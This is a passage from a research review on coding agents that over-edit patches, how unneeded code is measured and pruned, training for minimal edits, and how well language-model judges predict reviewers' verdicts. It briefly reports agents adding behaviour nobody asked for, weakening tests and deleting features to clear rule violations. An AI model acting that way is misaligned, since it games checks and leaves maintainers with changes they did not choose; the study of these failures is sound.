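Many reviewers would welcome the tests that agents add, since code owners often want a fix to come with a test. These tests were also fairly good at catching bugs. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' added tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the older tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught some bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of all those planted.

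A measure that counted tests as excess would mostly rank models by how many tests they write. GPT-6 Astra edited tests in all 400 of its patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367. When every kind of edit is counted, necessity precision is 28% for GPT-6 Astra and 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. When only code is counted, it is 89% and 93%.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in a SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded. Almost none of these were left over from debugging, though Goel and colleagues had expected many to be leftovers that a tool could remove at the end. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while constructing the fix, 11% while revising it, and only 4% while exploring the code or investigating the bug. The `parse_date()` example is unusual in this respect.

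Most of the unneeded code changed how the program behaved, so reviewers can't skip it as harmless. For each unneeded block, Goel and colleagues had a language model write short programs, called probes, that ran the affected code and printed the results. They ran the probes with and without the block, and the results differed for 89% of the 3,559 blocks they could probe. For example, a block might raise or hide an error on some unusual input. The other 11% had no visible effect, often because they repeated an existing check.

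A block that changes behaviour may still be necessary, because the tests may have missed something the fix needed. To check this, Goel and colleagues also ran the probes on the developer's patch. For 35% of the probed blocks, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch, so both had handled a case that the tests left out. For 45%, it behaved like the agent's patch with the block removed. These blocks come closest to what a reviewer would call an unwanted change.

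### Do agents over-edit more than developers?

The answer depends on what counts as needed. The table shows the average necessity precision of code on SWE-bench Verified under three definitions.

| A code block is needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 points |
| makes a test fail, or removes behaviour that the developer's patch also has | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 points |
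| makes a test fail, or changes any behaviour that the probes detect | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 points |

Tests alone probably overstate how much of a developer's patch is unnecessary. Judged that way, 434 of the 1,317 code blocks in developers' merged fixes (33%) were unneeded, and agents appear to write slightly less unneeded code than developers. But when Goel and colleagues probed 432 of those 434 blocks, removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 84% of cases, so the tests probably didn't cover what most of the blocks did.

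(The 33% is not comparable with the agents' 11%. The first is a share of all blocks and the second an average over patches, in which every patch with a single code block scores 100%. As a share of all blocks, the agents' figure is about 26%.)

The second definition corrects for thin tests, and it turns the agents' lead into a deficit of 4.5 points. It also favours developers by design, because it compares every block with the developer's patch. A developer's block always matches, so it counts as unneeded only if it does nothing that the probes can detect. An agent never saw that patch, so if it handles a real problem that the developer overlooked, the block counts against it.

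The third definition applies the same standard to agents and developers, but it is too lenient because it would count the change to `timeout=60` as needed. Together, the three results suggest that agents leave about as little dead code as developers do but add more behaviour that the developers did not choose to add.

Judged by the tests alone, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per solved task and Gemini left 1.23. Across all 18 models, the share of tasks solved was almost unrelated to the share of code that was needed.

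On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59 between tasks solved and necessity precision). Stronger models may embellish more when a task allows it, or they may handle more cases that the tests leave out, which would be a strength. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because its probes covered only SWE-bench Verified. The pattern also had exceptions. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly the same share of tasks, but 82% of Kimi's code blocks were needed to pass the tests, compared with 75% of Astra's.

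These verdicts have not yet been checked against human judgment. Goel and colleagues have prepared 80 blocks for people to label as required or excessive, but no one has labelled them, and people may not agree on which changes are unnecessary. The best support so far is indirect. Of the blocks that the method marked as unneeded, 43% lay outside every function that the developer had touched, compared with 18% of all the agents' code blocks. Block size showed no such link to the verdicts. The method evidently detects something real, but it is too imprecise to justify deleting code on that basis alone.

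### Planting bugs in small functions

If researchers break working code themselves, they know the smallest fix from the start. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. No fix had to touch more than two lines. They measured how far each repair went beyond the smallest one:

excess = distance(buggy code, model's code) − distance(buggy code, correct code)

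The distance between two versions of a function is the number of tokens that have to change, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a bug affects one token in a 50-token function and a model replaces 11 tokens to fix it. The model's distance is 11/50 and the smallest fix's is 1/50, so the excess is 0.2. The average across the leading models was 0.195, so a typical working repair changed about a fifth of the function unnecessarily.

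One function had an off-by-one error in a boundary, which a one-line change could fix. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and added 60, which checked the inputs, converted their types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Both fixes passed the same five tests. In a sample of the largest rewrites, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task from scratch instead of repairing the existing code, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects.

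Unlike the Microsoft measure, this one has been checked against human judgment. Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of repairs. When they reached a decision, they found the repair with lower excess easier to review 95% of the time. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, 82% of the clear cases contained unnecessary edits. The other 18% were valid fixes of a different kind.

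*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also uses planted bugs, and measures the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. On bugs that a one-line change would fix, no model exceeded 72%, even when told to make minimal edits. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of the programs, but only 40% of the lines it edited were needed. More recent models did better on a second set with longer bugs, where Claude Opus 4.7 reached 78% and GPT-5.5 reached 61%. Letting models see the test results and try again raised the pass rate but not the share of edited lines that were needed. Claude Code, a full coding agent, scored only about 50% on a sample of the one-line bugs.

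These results look far worse than Microsoft's 11%, partly because the studies measure different things. Microsoft's method might treat GPT-5.4's 60 added lines as one block. Removing that block would bring the bug back, so all 60 lines would count as needed. The 11% therefore leaves out most over-editing inside a block. Such rewrites were probably uncommon on SWE-bench Verified, though, because the median model changed less code than developers did. Models probably rewrite more in small test functions than in real projects. Zhu's tasks require the model to return the whole function, while an agent working in a large file usually replaces only the lines it is changing.

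### Does it help to ask for a small patch?

On small functions, asking a model to preserve the original code reduces unnecessary changes. When Zhu and colleagues added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings they tried. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points without the instruction to make minimal edits.

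Asking a model to keep its edits small can also do nothing, or do harm. When Yang and colleagues tried it on a small open model, the average edit distance rose slightly, from 143 to 149 characters. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on GPT-4 with bugs in Verilog, a hardware design language. The share of repairs that were correct and no larger than the reference rose from 2% to 22%, but the share that were correct, whatever their size, fell from 70% to 56%.

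For whole repositories, Luo and colleagues conclude that asking for minimal changes barely helps. Systems whose prompts included this request produced patches 209% larger than the developers', compared with 191% for systems whose prompts did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the systems used different models and tools, and a team may have added the instruction because its patches were already too long. Other design choices were associated with much larger differences. For example, systems that revised a patch several times produced patches 406% larger than the developers', compared with 96% for systems that did not.

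A proper test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the request. Goel and colleagues planned such an experiment but have not run it. Adding the request takes almost no effort, so a team might as well try it, as long as it also tracks the pass rate.

### Cutting a patch down afterwards

Stopping an agent earlier does little to shrink its patch. When Goel and colleagues stopped agents as soon as their own tests passed, the number of code blocks fell by only 2%, because most of the unneeded code was already there. A team can instead let the agent finish and then remove what the patch doesn't need.

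Two other methods worked better. In a self-audit, the model that wrote the patch, or a closely related one, has to justify each change in the finished patch and drops those it can't justify. In test-based pruning, software removes one block at a time and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass. Neither method uses the benchmark's hidden tests, which a team would not have in practice.

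| | Self-audit | Test-based pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Removed blocks that were unneeded (precision) | 66% | 46% |
| Unneeded blocks that the method removed (recall) | 36% | 67% |
| Patches that still solve the task | 98% | 89% |

Pruning finds nearly twice the share of unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removes are needed. The needed blocks usually handle a case that neither set of tests covers.

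Pruning is less safe than the 89% suggests, because that figure includes 1,468 patches, out of 2,495, that pruning could not change. These patches have a single code block, and the software never removes a patch's last block. Of the remaining 1,027 patches, about 270 stopped working, or roughly one in four. Pruning also needs tests that it can rerun reliably on their own, and most patches in the study had no such tests.

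The self-audit looks like the better default, though about a third of the blocks it removes are needed. Combining the methods hardly helps. When Goel and colleagues removed only the blocks that both methods rejected, precision was 68% and recall 27%. A cautious team could show the reviewer the blocks that the audit flags instead of deleting them.

Luo and colleagues trained a separate model, RECAP, to rewrite finished patches more concisely. It restructures code as well as deleting it, and in one case replaced four nearly identical `if` statements with a loop. Most of the 5,540 training examples came from concise human patches that another language model had inflated. RECAP first learned to turn long patches into short ones, then to prefer the human patch to its own longer attempts. The second stage was essential because, after the first, RECAP cut so much code that three of the four repair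 systems whose patches it rewrote lost between 60 and 74 solved tasks each.

RECAP's two stages together cut the average patch from 242% larger than the developers' patch to 4% larger. One system solved 24 more tasks as a result, two solved four more and one solved four fewer. When Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no special training, shorten the same patches, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks.

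RECAP's headline gain of up to 42 tasks comes from a mode that runs the benchmark's hidden tests and restores the original patch whenever the shorter one fails. This mode can't break a working patch, but a team fixing a new bug has no hidden tests to run, so the results without it are a better guide. In those results, RECAP broke between 19 and 28 working patches per system and repaired between 23 and 43 broken ones.

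### Training models to make smaller edits

Ordinary training may cause over-editing. Ke and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores. When they scored repairs only on correctness, the model got better at fixing bugs, but its edits grew. They then added a penalty that gave larger correct repairs lower scores than smaller ones. The penalty applied only once enough of the model's attempts at a bug succeeded, so patch size did not affect the score while the model was still learning to fix that bug.

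The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. A repair counts as precise if it is correct and changes no more than the reference fix.

| Training | Python: correct | Python: precise | Verilog: correct | Verilog: precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 61% | 57% | 37% |
| None, but with a request for minimal changes | 87% | 67% | 57% | 38% |
| Reward for correctness | 90% | 47% | 68% | 8% |
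| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91% | 82% | 69% | 68% |

Adding the size penalty did not reduce correctness in either language. Zhu and colleagues found a similar result with a harsher reward, which scored a working repair with an excess above 0.3 lower than a broken one. They also compared training with this reward to ordinary fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples of minimal repairs. The fine-tuned model fixed 93% of bugs of the kinds it had trained on but only 46% of new kinds. The model trained with rewards fixed about 80% of the familiar kinds and 78% of the new ones.

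Yang and colleagues got better results than ordinary fine-tuning with a method called PAFT, which lines up the buggy code with the fixed code and finds the tokens that appear in both. Mistakes on those tokens count double during training, so the model learns to copy what was already right. In one Java bug, a loop stopped early because it used `break` instead of `continue`. Before fine-tuning, the model rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, it fixed the loop but added an unnecessary check. After PAFT, it only changed `break` to `continue`.

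On the Java bugs in the Defects4J benchmark, PAFT raised one model's success rate from 5.8% to 10.1% and cut its average edit distance from 143 to 81 characters. Quadrupling the weight of the copied tokens worked less well than doubling it, probably because the model then learned too little about what to change.

All of this training used small models, mostly on single functions or files, and the skill may not carry over to large projects. Luo and colleagues used a model trained with Ke's method to write patches for SWE-bench Verified, giving it the files and context that four repair systems had collected. It solved 49 to 102 fewer tasks than those systems. Some of that loss must come from replacing a strong model with a weak one. Nobody seems to have tried penalising unnecessary edits while training a leading model on repository tasks.

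### When the larger patch is better

The smallest patch that passes the tests can be the wrong one to merge. Suppose the project had no `read_body` helper and a dozen functions crashed on an empty reply, but the new test covered only `fetch_name`. The bare guard would pass but leave the other eleven functions crashing. A much longer patch could put the check in one shared function and call it everywhere, but the method of Goel and colleagues would mark most of that patch's blocks as unneeded. Many maintainers would still prefer the longer patch. Others would merge the guard now and ask for the rest in a separate patch, because separate patches are easier to review and undo.

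Pressure to keep patches small may also make them less likely to be correct. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) tested ways of having models repair Terraform files, which describe servers and networks. A prompt that made the model list its changes in a strict format gave the smallest patches, typically altering 7–9% of the lines, but only 32–42% of the repairs were correct. Letting the model check its work and try again gave somewhat larger patches, and 68–92% were correct. The strict format or the lack of a second try could explain much of the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patch size.

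Some teams limit in advance which files an agent may edit. This prevents sprawling patches but can block a correct fix. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) considers what should happen when an agent needs to edit a file outside its limits. The team could forbid the edit, let the agent make it and record the reason, or require the agent to ask a person or another agent first. Asking a person seems best when the extra change is large or alters behaviour, because the maintainer can then decide whether the project wants the change before anyone has to review it.

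## Can a language model predict a reviewer's verdict?

Reviewers' verdicts are often inconsistent, which limits how well a model judge can predict them. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the reference patches, all of which their projects had already merged.

### How well do people agree?

In a study at Google, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three of their researchers judge 52 passing patches for five bugs. Each researcher read the bug report and the reference patch, wrote a rubric listing the requirements for a valid fix, and then labelled every patch valid or invalid. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was only 0.31.

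Kappa compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each accept half of the patches. They would agree on 50% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, their agreement is 30 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.6. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two reviewers who each accept 90% of patches would agree on 82% by chance, so 80% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero. A widely used scale calls 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate" and 0.61–0.80 "substantial", but these cut-offs are only a convention.

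The Google raters disagreed about what had caused a bug, how many unnecessary changes to tolerate, and which requirements a fix had to meet beyond working. Sometimes one of them had misread the code. The rubrics also had a large effect on their verdicts. When raters judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric, their new verdicts agreed only weakly with their own earlier ones (0.35 to 0.49), while two people using the same rubric agreed more closely (0.53 to 0.84). The researchers then wrote shared rubrics to a common template and gave them to three new raters, whose agreement was 0.66.

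A shared rubric makes verdicts more consistent but not necessarily correct. If the rubric includes a requirement that the project's maintainers don't care about, the raters will all wrongly reject the same patches.

In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) asked 35 professional developers the narrower question of whether a patch behaved the same as the reference patch. The 189 patches came from repair tools that predate language models, and five developers judged each one. All five agreed on 118 patches (62.4%), and the average kappa between pairs of developers was 0.69.

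Some of the remaining disagreement came from uncertainty. Leaving out "I don't know" answers raises full agreement to 155 patches, or 82%. Some of the disagreement was probably error. Le and colleagues emailed 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five switched to the majority's answer.

People would probably agree less about whether a patch is acceptable, because a patch can behave exactly like the reference and still use a library the team has dropped. Wu and colleagues also note that these developers did not maintain the projects, so they had no direct knowledge of unwritten requirements.

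### Meta's judge

The judge that Maddila and colleagues built at Meta uses a small model based on Llama, Meta's family of language models. Its prompt explains the task and shows ten acceptable and ten unacceptable patches. The model then receives a new patch, with no other information about the bug or project, and outputs a reason and a label. Meta's system discards patches labelled unacceptable.

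To test the judge, engineers labelled 244 of the repair agent's patches. The paper reports how many of each kind the judge discarded, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| Engineers' label | Judge discarded | Judge let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 72 | 115 | 187 |
| Acceptable | 11 | 46 | 57 |
| Total | 83 | 161 | 244 |

The paper's results table appears to have its row labels swapped. It gives a precision of 0.286 and a recall of 0.807 for "unacceptable", and 0.867 and 0.385 for "acceptable". But 72 of the 83 discarded patches were unacceptable (a precision of 0.867), and the judge caught 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches (a recall of 0.385). The other pair belongs to the acceptable patches, since 46 of the 161 patches kept were acceptable (0.286), out of 57 acceptable patches in total (0.807). The paper's introduction also gives 0.867 as the precision for low-quality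 patches.

The judge's precision of 87% is only ten points better than chance, because 77% of the patches were unacceptable to begin with. It discarded 72 unacceptable patches and 11 acceptable ones, while discarding the same number at random would have removed about 64 and 19. Its kappa with the engineers works out to 0.12. Screening raised the share of acceptable patches from 23.4% to 28.6%, so engineers would still have refused about seven in ten of the patches that reached them.

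Even these figures may overstate how well the judge performs. Meta's team revised the prompt several times, and the paper does not mention using a separate set of patches to choose the final version. If the team chose the prompt and tested the judge on the same 244 patches, the judge would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

The judge's limited input is one likely reason for the weak result. A model given only the old-library patch to `fetch_name` has no evidence that the team has abandoned `oldhttp`, unless one of the twenty examples shows it. Without the bug report or the failing test, it also can't reliably identify which lines the fix needed. The model's size may have mattered too, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

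### A rubric for each bug

Shi and colleagues gave their judge much more to work with. They studied bugs found by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for faults such as two threads changing the same data at once. The method has three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the bug report and the reference patch and drafts a rubric. The template asks for the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions.
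2. A developer corrects the draft and notes the reason for each edit. A second developer checks the changes.
3. For each patch, the same model receives the bug report, the patch and the edited rubric. It writes out its reasoning and labels the patch valid or invalid.

Developers edit the rubric once per bug, and the judge can then apply it to any number of patches.

One rubric in the paper concerns a class that had gained a new variable with no starting value, so later code read whatever happened to be in memory. A valid patch had to fix this in the file that defines the class, not work around it in the test, and had to set the variable to the value that means "not set" on the line that declares it. The requirement about the declaring line goes beyond fixing the bug. Setting the variable in every constructor (the code that runs when a program creates an object) could also stop the error but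 would break the rubric.

The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, typically by about 14% of their length and mostly by deleting text. In 31 drafts they removed requirements that a correct fix didn't need, such as extra tests or comments. Ten drafts followed the reference patch so closely that they would have ruled out other good solutions, and nine contained errors, including invented explanations of the bug.

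Shi and colleagues tested the judge on 115 passing patches for 48 bugs. Three raters labelled each patch using the edited rubric and resolved disagreements by discussion. They labelled 44 patches valid and 71 invalid. The published scores imply that the judge accepted 41 of the valid patches and 22 of the invalid ones, so it agreed with the raters on 90 of 115 patches, or 78%. Agreement expected by chance was 49%, which gives a kappa of 0.57.

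On the 81 patches where the raters agreed from the start, kappa was 0.75. On the other 34, the judge matched the final label only 19 times, not much better than chance. A team could use this judge to settle clear cases, but it would help little with disputed ones.

Shi and colleagues also tried giving the judge other material in place of the edited rubric:

| What the judge received | Kappa, all 115 patches | Kappa, 81 clear patches | Valid patches accepted | Accepted patches that were valid |
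|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 0.57 | 0.75 | 93% | 65% |
| Unedited draft | 0.38 | 0.52 | 66% | 60% |
| Draft written without the template | 0.29 | 0.33 | 82% | 51% |
| Reference patch, no rubric | 0.39 | 0.44 | 84% | 56% |

Across all the patches, the unedited draft of the rubric was no more useful than the reference patch alone, so most of the rubric's benefit comes from the editing. When the judge used the draft, it rejected a third of the valid patches, largely because the draft required details specific to one solution.

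However, the comparison favours the edited rubric because the human raters used it too. A judge given only the reference patch had to infer requirements that the raters could read. The kappa of 0.57 therefore measures how well a model applies a rubric. It is weaker evidence about whether the model can predict a code owner's verdict, and it isn't directly comparable with the 0.12 for Meta's judge, which had to match engineers' general sense of what was acceptable.

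### 219 rejections

Shi and colleagues then ran the judge on a larger batch. Google's repair agent had made 20 attempts at each of 50 bugs, and 504 of the 1,000 patches passed the tests. The judge rejected 219 of those, or 43.5%. The researchers used a language model to group the reasons it gave:

| Reason for rejection | Share of the 219 |
|---|---|
| Broke a requirement in the rubric | 60.6% |
| Did not address the cause of the bug | 26.6% |
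| Incomplete | 7.3% |
| Introduced a new problem | 5.5% |

The largest group is about 133 patches, roughly a quarter of those that passed. The complaints about them concern style, idiom and scope, as well as design, memory management and performance. Some of these patches may have fixed the bug in a way the rubric did not allow.

The 43.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of patches that people would refuse. In the smaller test, the judge was more lenient than the raters, rejecting 52 patches where they rejected 71. If it made the same kinds of mistake at the same rates on all 504 patches, raters using the rubrics would have rejected about 60% of them. But code owners might be less strict than the rubrics and merge, for example, a patch that set the variable in a constructor.

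Some rejections were also plainly wrong. In five cases the judge's stated reason was that the code would not compile, although it had compiled and passed the tests. The rubric required a change to a header file and a matching new dependency, and the judge missed that the patch never used that header. The 504 patches are repeated attempts at 50 bugs, so one overly strict rubric could account for up to 20 rejections.

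### Where judges go wrong

The judge differed from the raters' final label on 25 patches, and the raters had initially disagreed with each other on 34. Similar problems caused both:

| Problem | Raters disagreed | Judge differed from final label |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a requirement | 15 | 10 |
| Unnecessary changes | 9 | 9 |
| Unclear or incomplete rubric | 8 | 6 |
| Whether the code worked | 2 | 0 |

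The method partly caused the problem with unnecessary changes. Developers deleted some requirements from the drafts as superfluous, including "changes must be minimal", so the raters and the judge had no rule for patches that fixed the bug but also did something else. Shi and colleagues now propose a universal rule that any unnecessary change makes a patch invalid. This would remove one source of disagreement, but the judge would still have to work out which changes were unnecessary. When Goel and colleagues had models audit finished patches for unneeded code, the models missed nearly two-thirds of it. The rule would also reject a useful fix because of one harmless extra line, which many maintainers would not do.

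Rubrics modelled on a single solution are easier to catch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition in which maintainers write the rubrics. Each task's author also writes a valid solution that differs from the standard one. The rubric is too rigid if this solution fails. To check whether the rubric is too lenient, the author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution.

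Language models that judge code can be too harsh or too lenient, depending on how they are set up. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when they check code against its requirements, and examines the biases that arise when the prompt asks for explanations and fixes. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier work that verdicts on code depend on the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt.

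A judge can also be strict about one kind of fault and miss another. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tests a judge of merge-conflict resolutions, which combine two programmers' clashing edits to the same lines. In 292 cases, the judge accepted only 65% of the resolutions that people had labelled acceptable, and none that they had labelled unacceptable. But it accepted four of the five resolutions that failed an automated check for properly formed code. A team should use a compiler or linter, rather than a judge, for any check those tools can do.

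### Writing the rubric without the answer

Google's rubrics start from a reference patch, so they work for testing a repair tool on old bugs. A new bug has no reference patch. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore the project and write the rubric from the issue and the existing code. The criteria cover which parts of the code the patch changes, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids things like weakened tests and mass renaming, and how the program should behave when it runs. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and a model judge marks it as met or not:

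score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

An agent might write four criteria for the `fetch_name` bug: return `None` for an empty reply (weight 3), send requests through `http` as the rest of the project does (2), leave the default timeout alone (2), and rename nothing (1). The patch that adds only the guard would score 1. The old-library patch and the timeout patch would each lose two of the eight points and score 0.75. Because the agent had looked at the rest of the project, its criteria could penalize the use of `oldhttp`, which Meta's judge could not do.

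Raghavendra and colleagues found that when patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on their rubrics, 54% of the failed criteria were useful, often because they pointed to a missed cause or an unhandled case. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or inconsistent with the task. GPT-5 made these classifications, so they too depend on a model's judgment. Human reference patches generally scored well but sometimes lost points because they made the change in a different place from the one the rubric specified.

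In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) adapted the method and told the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution could meet. The only information the agent got about the reference patch was the number of lines it changed, which determined the length of the rubric. Writing a rubric cost a median of 25 cents, and judging a patch cost half a cent. When a passing and a failing patch for the same task were compared, the passing one scored higher about 83% of the time. The instruction did not fully remove the bias toward the reference patch, since passing patches that resembled it still scored higher than other passing patches.

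Both teams mainly checked their scores against test results, which reveals little about whether reviewers would want a patch. A judge that matched the tests perfectly would approve all four patches to `fetch_name`, since all four pass. To find out whether these rubrics can predict a reviewer's verdict, someone would have to compare their scores with maintainers' decisions on passing patches.

### Do stronger models make better judges?

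*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of language models as judges in software engineering, published up to August 2025. Only five of them had models judge code patches.

In 2026, model judges agreed fairly well with people when the question was specific. The judge in *ProjDevBench* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.71 with human reviewers on whether a submission broke explicit requirements. Results were more mixed for broader questions about quality. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) used 18 model judges, each counting one type of problem in a patch, such as problems that reviewers commonly raise. Their counts correlated at 0.40 to 0.68 with those of two experienced Java developers.

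Consistency alone is not evidence that a model's verdicts are accurate. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers about codebases five times, and its verdicts agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.98, but a judge that made the same mistakes every time would score just as high.

The most direct evidence again comes from Meta. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, a far stronger model than the one in Meta's first judge, and adjusted its instructions automatically. The judge first labels patches whose outcomes are known. Another model then reads the cases the judge got wrong and proposes changes to its instructions. Every new reason to reject a patch must come with a reason to accept one, so that the judge doesn't drift towards rejecting everything. The method repeats these steps up to five times and keeps the version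 of the instructions that does best on a separate set of patches.

Shahidi and colleagues first had the judge predict whether an AI agent's patches passed their tests. The judge was given the reference patch but not the tests. On 85 new patches, of which 13 had failed, the adjustment raised agreement with the test results from 0.36 to 0.60 on Scott's pi, a measure closely related to kappa. The judge identified 64% of the failures, up from 50%, and wrongly predicted failure for fewer of the passing patches.

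Without the reference patch, the adjusted judge scored only 0.35 and caught five of 13 failures in the set used to choose its instructions. The researchers then told another model which patches had failed and asked it to explain each failure from the patch. It could not explain 12 of the 13.

People did no better. Two teams of engineers read the patches and their descriptions for 36 failures, spending about five minutes on each. One team recognised three as incorrect and the other recognised four. They called about half of the failing patches correct and most of the rest impossible to decide. A stronger model alone can't solve this problem, because the material given to the judge and the engineers did not contain the evidence.

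### Predicting real merge decisions

Shahidi and colleagues also tried to predict whether Meta's engineers would merge or abandon patches from a performance-improving agent. These outcomes take no extra effort to collect, but an abandoned patch is not always bad. For 60% of the patches abandoned after review, a model given the outcome could find no explanation for it in the patch. Some reviewers' comments mentioned duplicates or work that another change had replaced, and a cleanup bot had closed other patches because they were old. Peralta and colleagues had the same problem on GitHub.

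The researchers removed unexplained cases from the training examples and used the rest to update a judge designed for an earlier version of the agent's workflow. They then compared both judges on patches that they had kept out of the update. The older ones came from the workflow for which the original judge was designed:

| | Original judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|
| **17 recent patches** | | |
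| Merged patches accepted | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Abandoned patches rejected | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Agreement (Scott's pi) | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| **16 older patches** | | |
| Merged patches accepted | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Abandoned patches rejected | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Agreement (Scott's pi) | 0.50 | −0.02 |

The updated judge would have let through 12 of the 17 recent patches, and engineers merged eight of them. Using it as a filter would raise the share of merged patches from 47% to 67%, a much larger gain than Meta's first judge achieved. But with so few patches, the improvement in agreement could be anywhere from zero to 0.74. The two projects also involve different agents and definitions of a good patch, so the stronger model may not explain the difference.

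On the older patches, the updated judge did no better than chance. A judge's instructions can evidently go out of date when the agent's work changes, so a team that changes its repair tool should retest its judge. Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem with older software for spotting incorrect patches. When researchers retested nine of these checkers on patches from a different repair tool, those that relied on similarity or learned patterns did worse.

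Another problem with using real decisions as labels is that engineers may see the judge's verdict before they decide. They may then abandon a patch because the verdict was negative, which makes the verdict appear correct. Shahidi and colleagues checked for this in a larger comparison of 43 recent patches. The updated judge's advantage was slightly larger on the 36 patches that dated from before engineers could see the original judge's verdicts.

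Even good labels and a detailed rubric may leave out part of what reviewers respond to. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared two ways of predicting people's choices, including whether maintainers merged a GitHub pull request. The first used only scores from written criteria and automatic checks. The second also learned directly from the text and past decisions. In software engineering, the first fell 8–28% short of the second, depending on the task. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that this gap is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Still, the gap is a reason for a team with thousands of past reviews to try training a judge on those decisions as well as writing rubrics.

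## What does filtering patches gain and cost?

A judge that is often wrong can still be useful as one check among several. Google and Meta both pass their repair tools' patches through a series of filters before a reviewer sees them. Every filter removes some good patches along with the bad ones, so it is worth using only if the reviewing time it saves outweighs the fixes it loses.

### Five stages

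A full pipeline runs in this order:

| Stage | What it can stop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Decline unsuitable bugs | Attempts at vague reports and very hard bugs | Any unwelcome patch for a bug that looks easy |
| Build the code and run the tests | Code that doesn't compile or breaks tested behaviour | All four patches to `fetch_name` |
| Run linters and static analysis | `oldhttp`, if the team has banned it, and names that break a written rule | The change to `timeout=60` |
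| Have a model review the patch | Fixes that miss the cause, and edits the bug report didn't call for | Breaches of conventions the model doesn't know about |
| Show the patch to a person | Anything the reviewer notices | Faults the reviewer has no time to look for |

The number of incorrect patches that tests leave for later stages to catch depends on the kind of bug. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave Google's repair agent, Passerine, 20 attempts at each of 178 bugs. For 50 of these bugs, a test failed when the test suite ran in a certain order. Passerine produced a passing patch for 68% of the 50 but a correct one for only 24%, partly because the check reran the tests in only one failing order. The gap was smaller for bugs found by sanitizers (78% passing, 62% correct) and bugs reported by people (26% passing, 18% correct).

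*CodeCureAgent* (2025) shows how much static analysis can add. The tool repairs Java code flagged by a static analyser, and it approves a patch only if the patch passes a build, a new analysis and the project's tests. It approved patches for 968 of 1,000 warnings. Skipping the tests would have let through nine patches that the three checks together rejected, and skipping both the tests and the static analysis would have let through 123. Static analysis matters more than usual here because the task is to clear a warning.

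A patch that fails a check need not be discarded. CodeCureAgent sends the error messages back to the agent, which can try again. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) similarly uses outside checkers to report violations of project rules that tests usually miss. It also checks whether the agent has removed features, since deleting the offending code is an easy way to clear a violation.

### Declining bugs before repair

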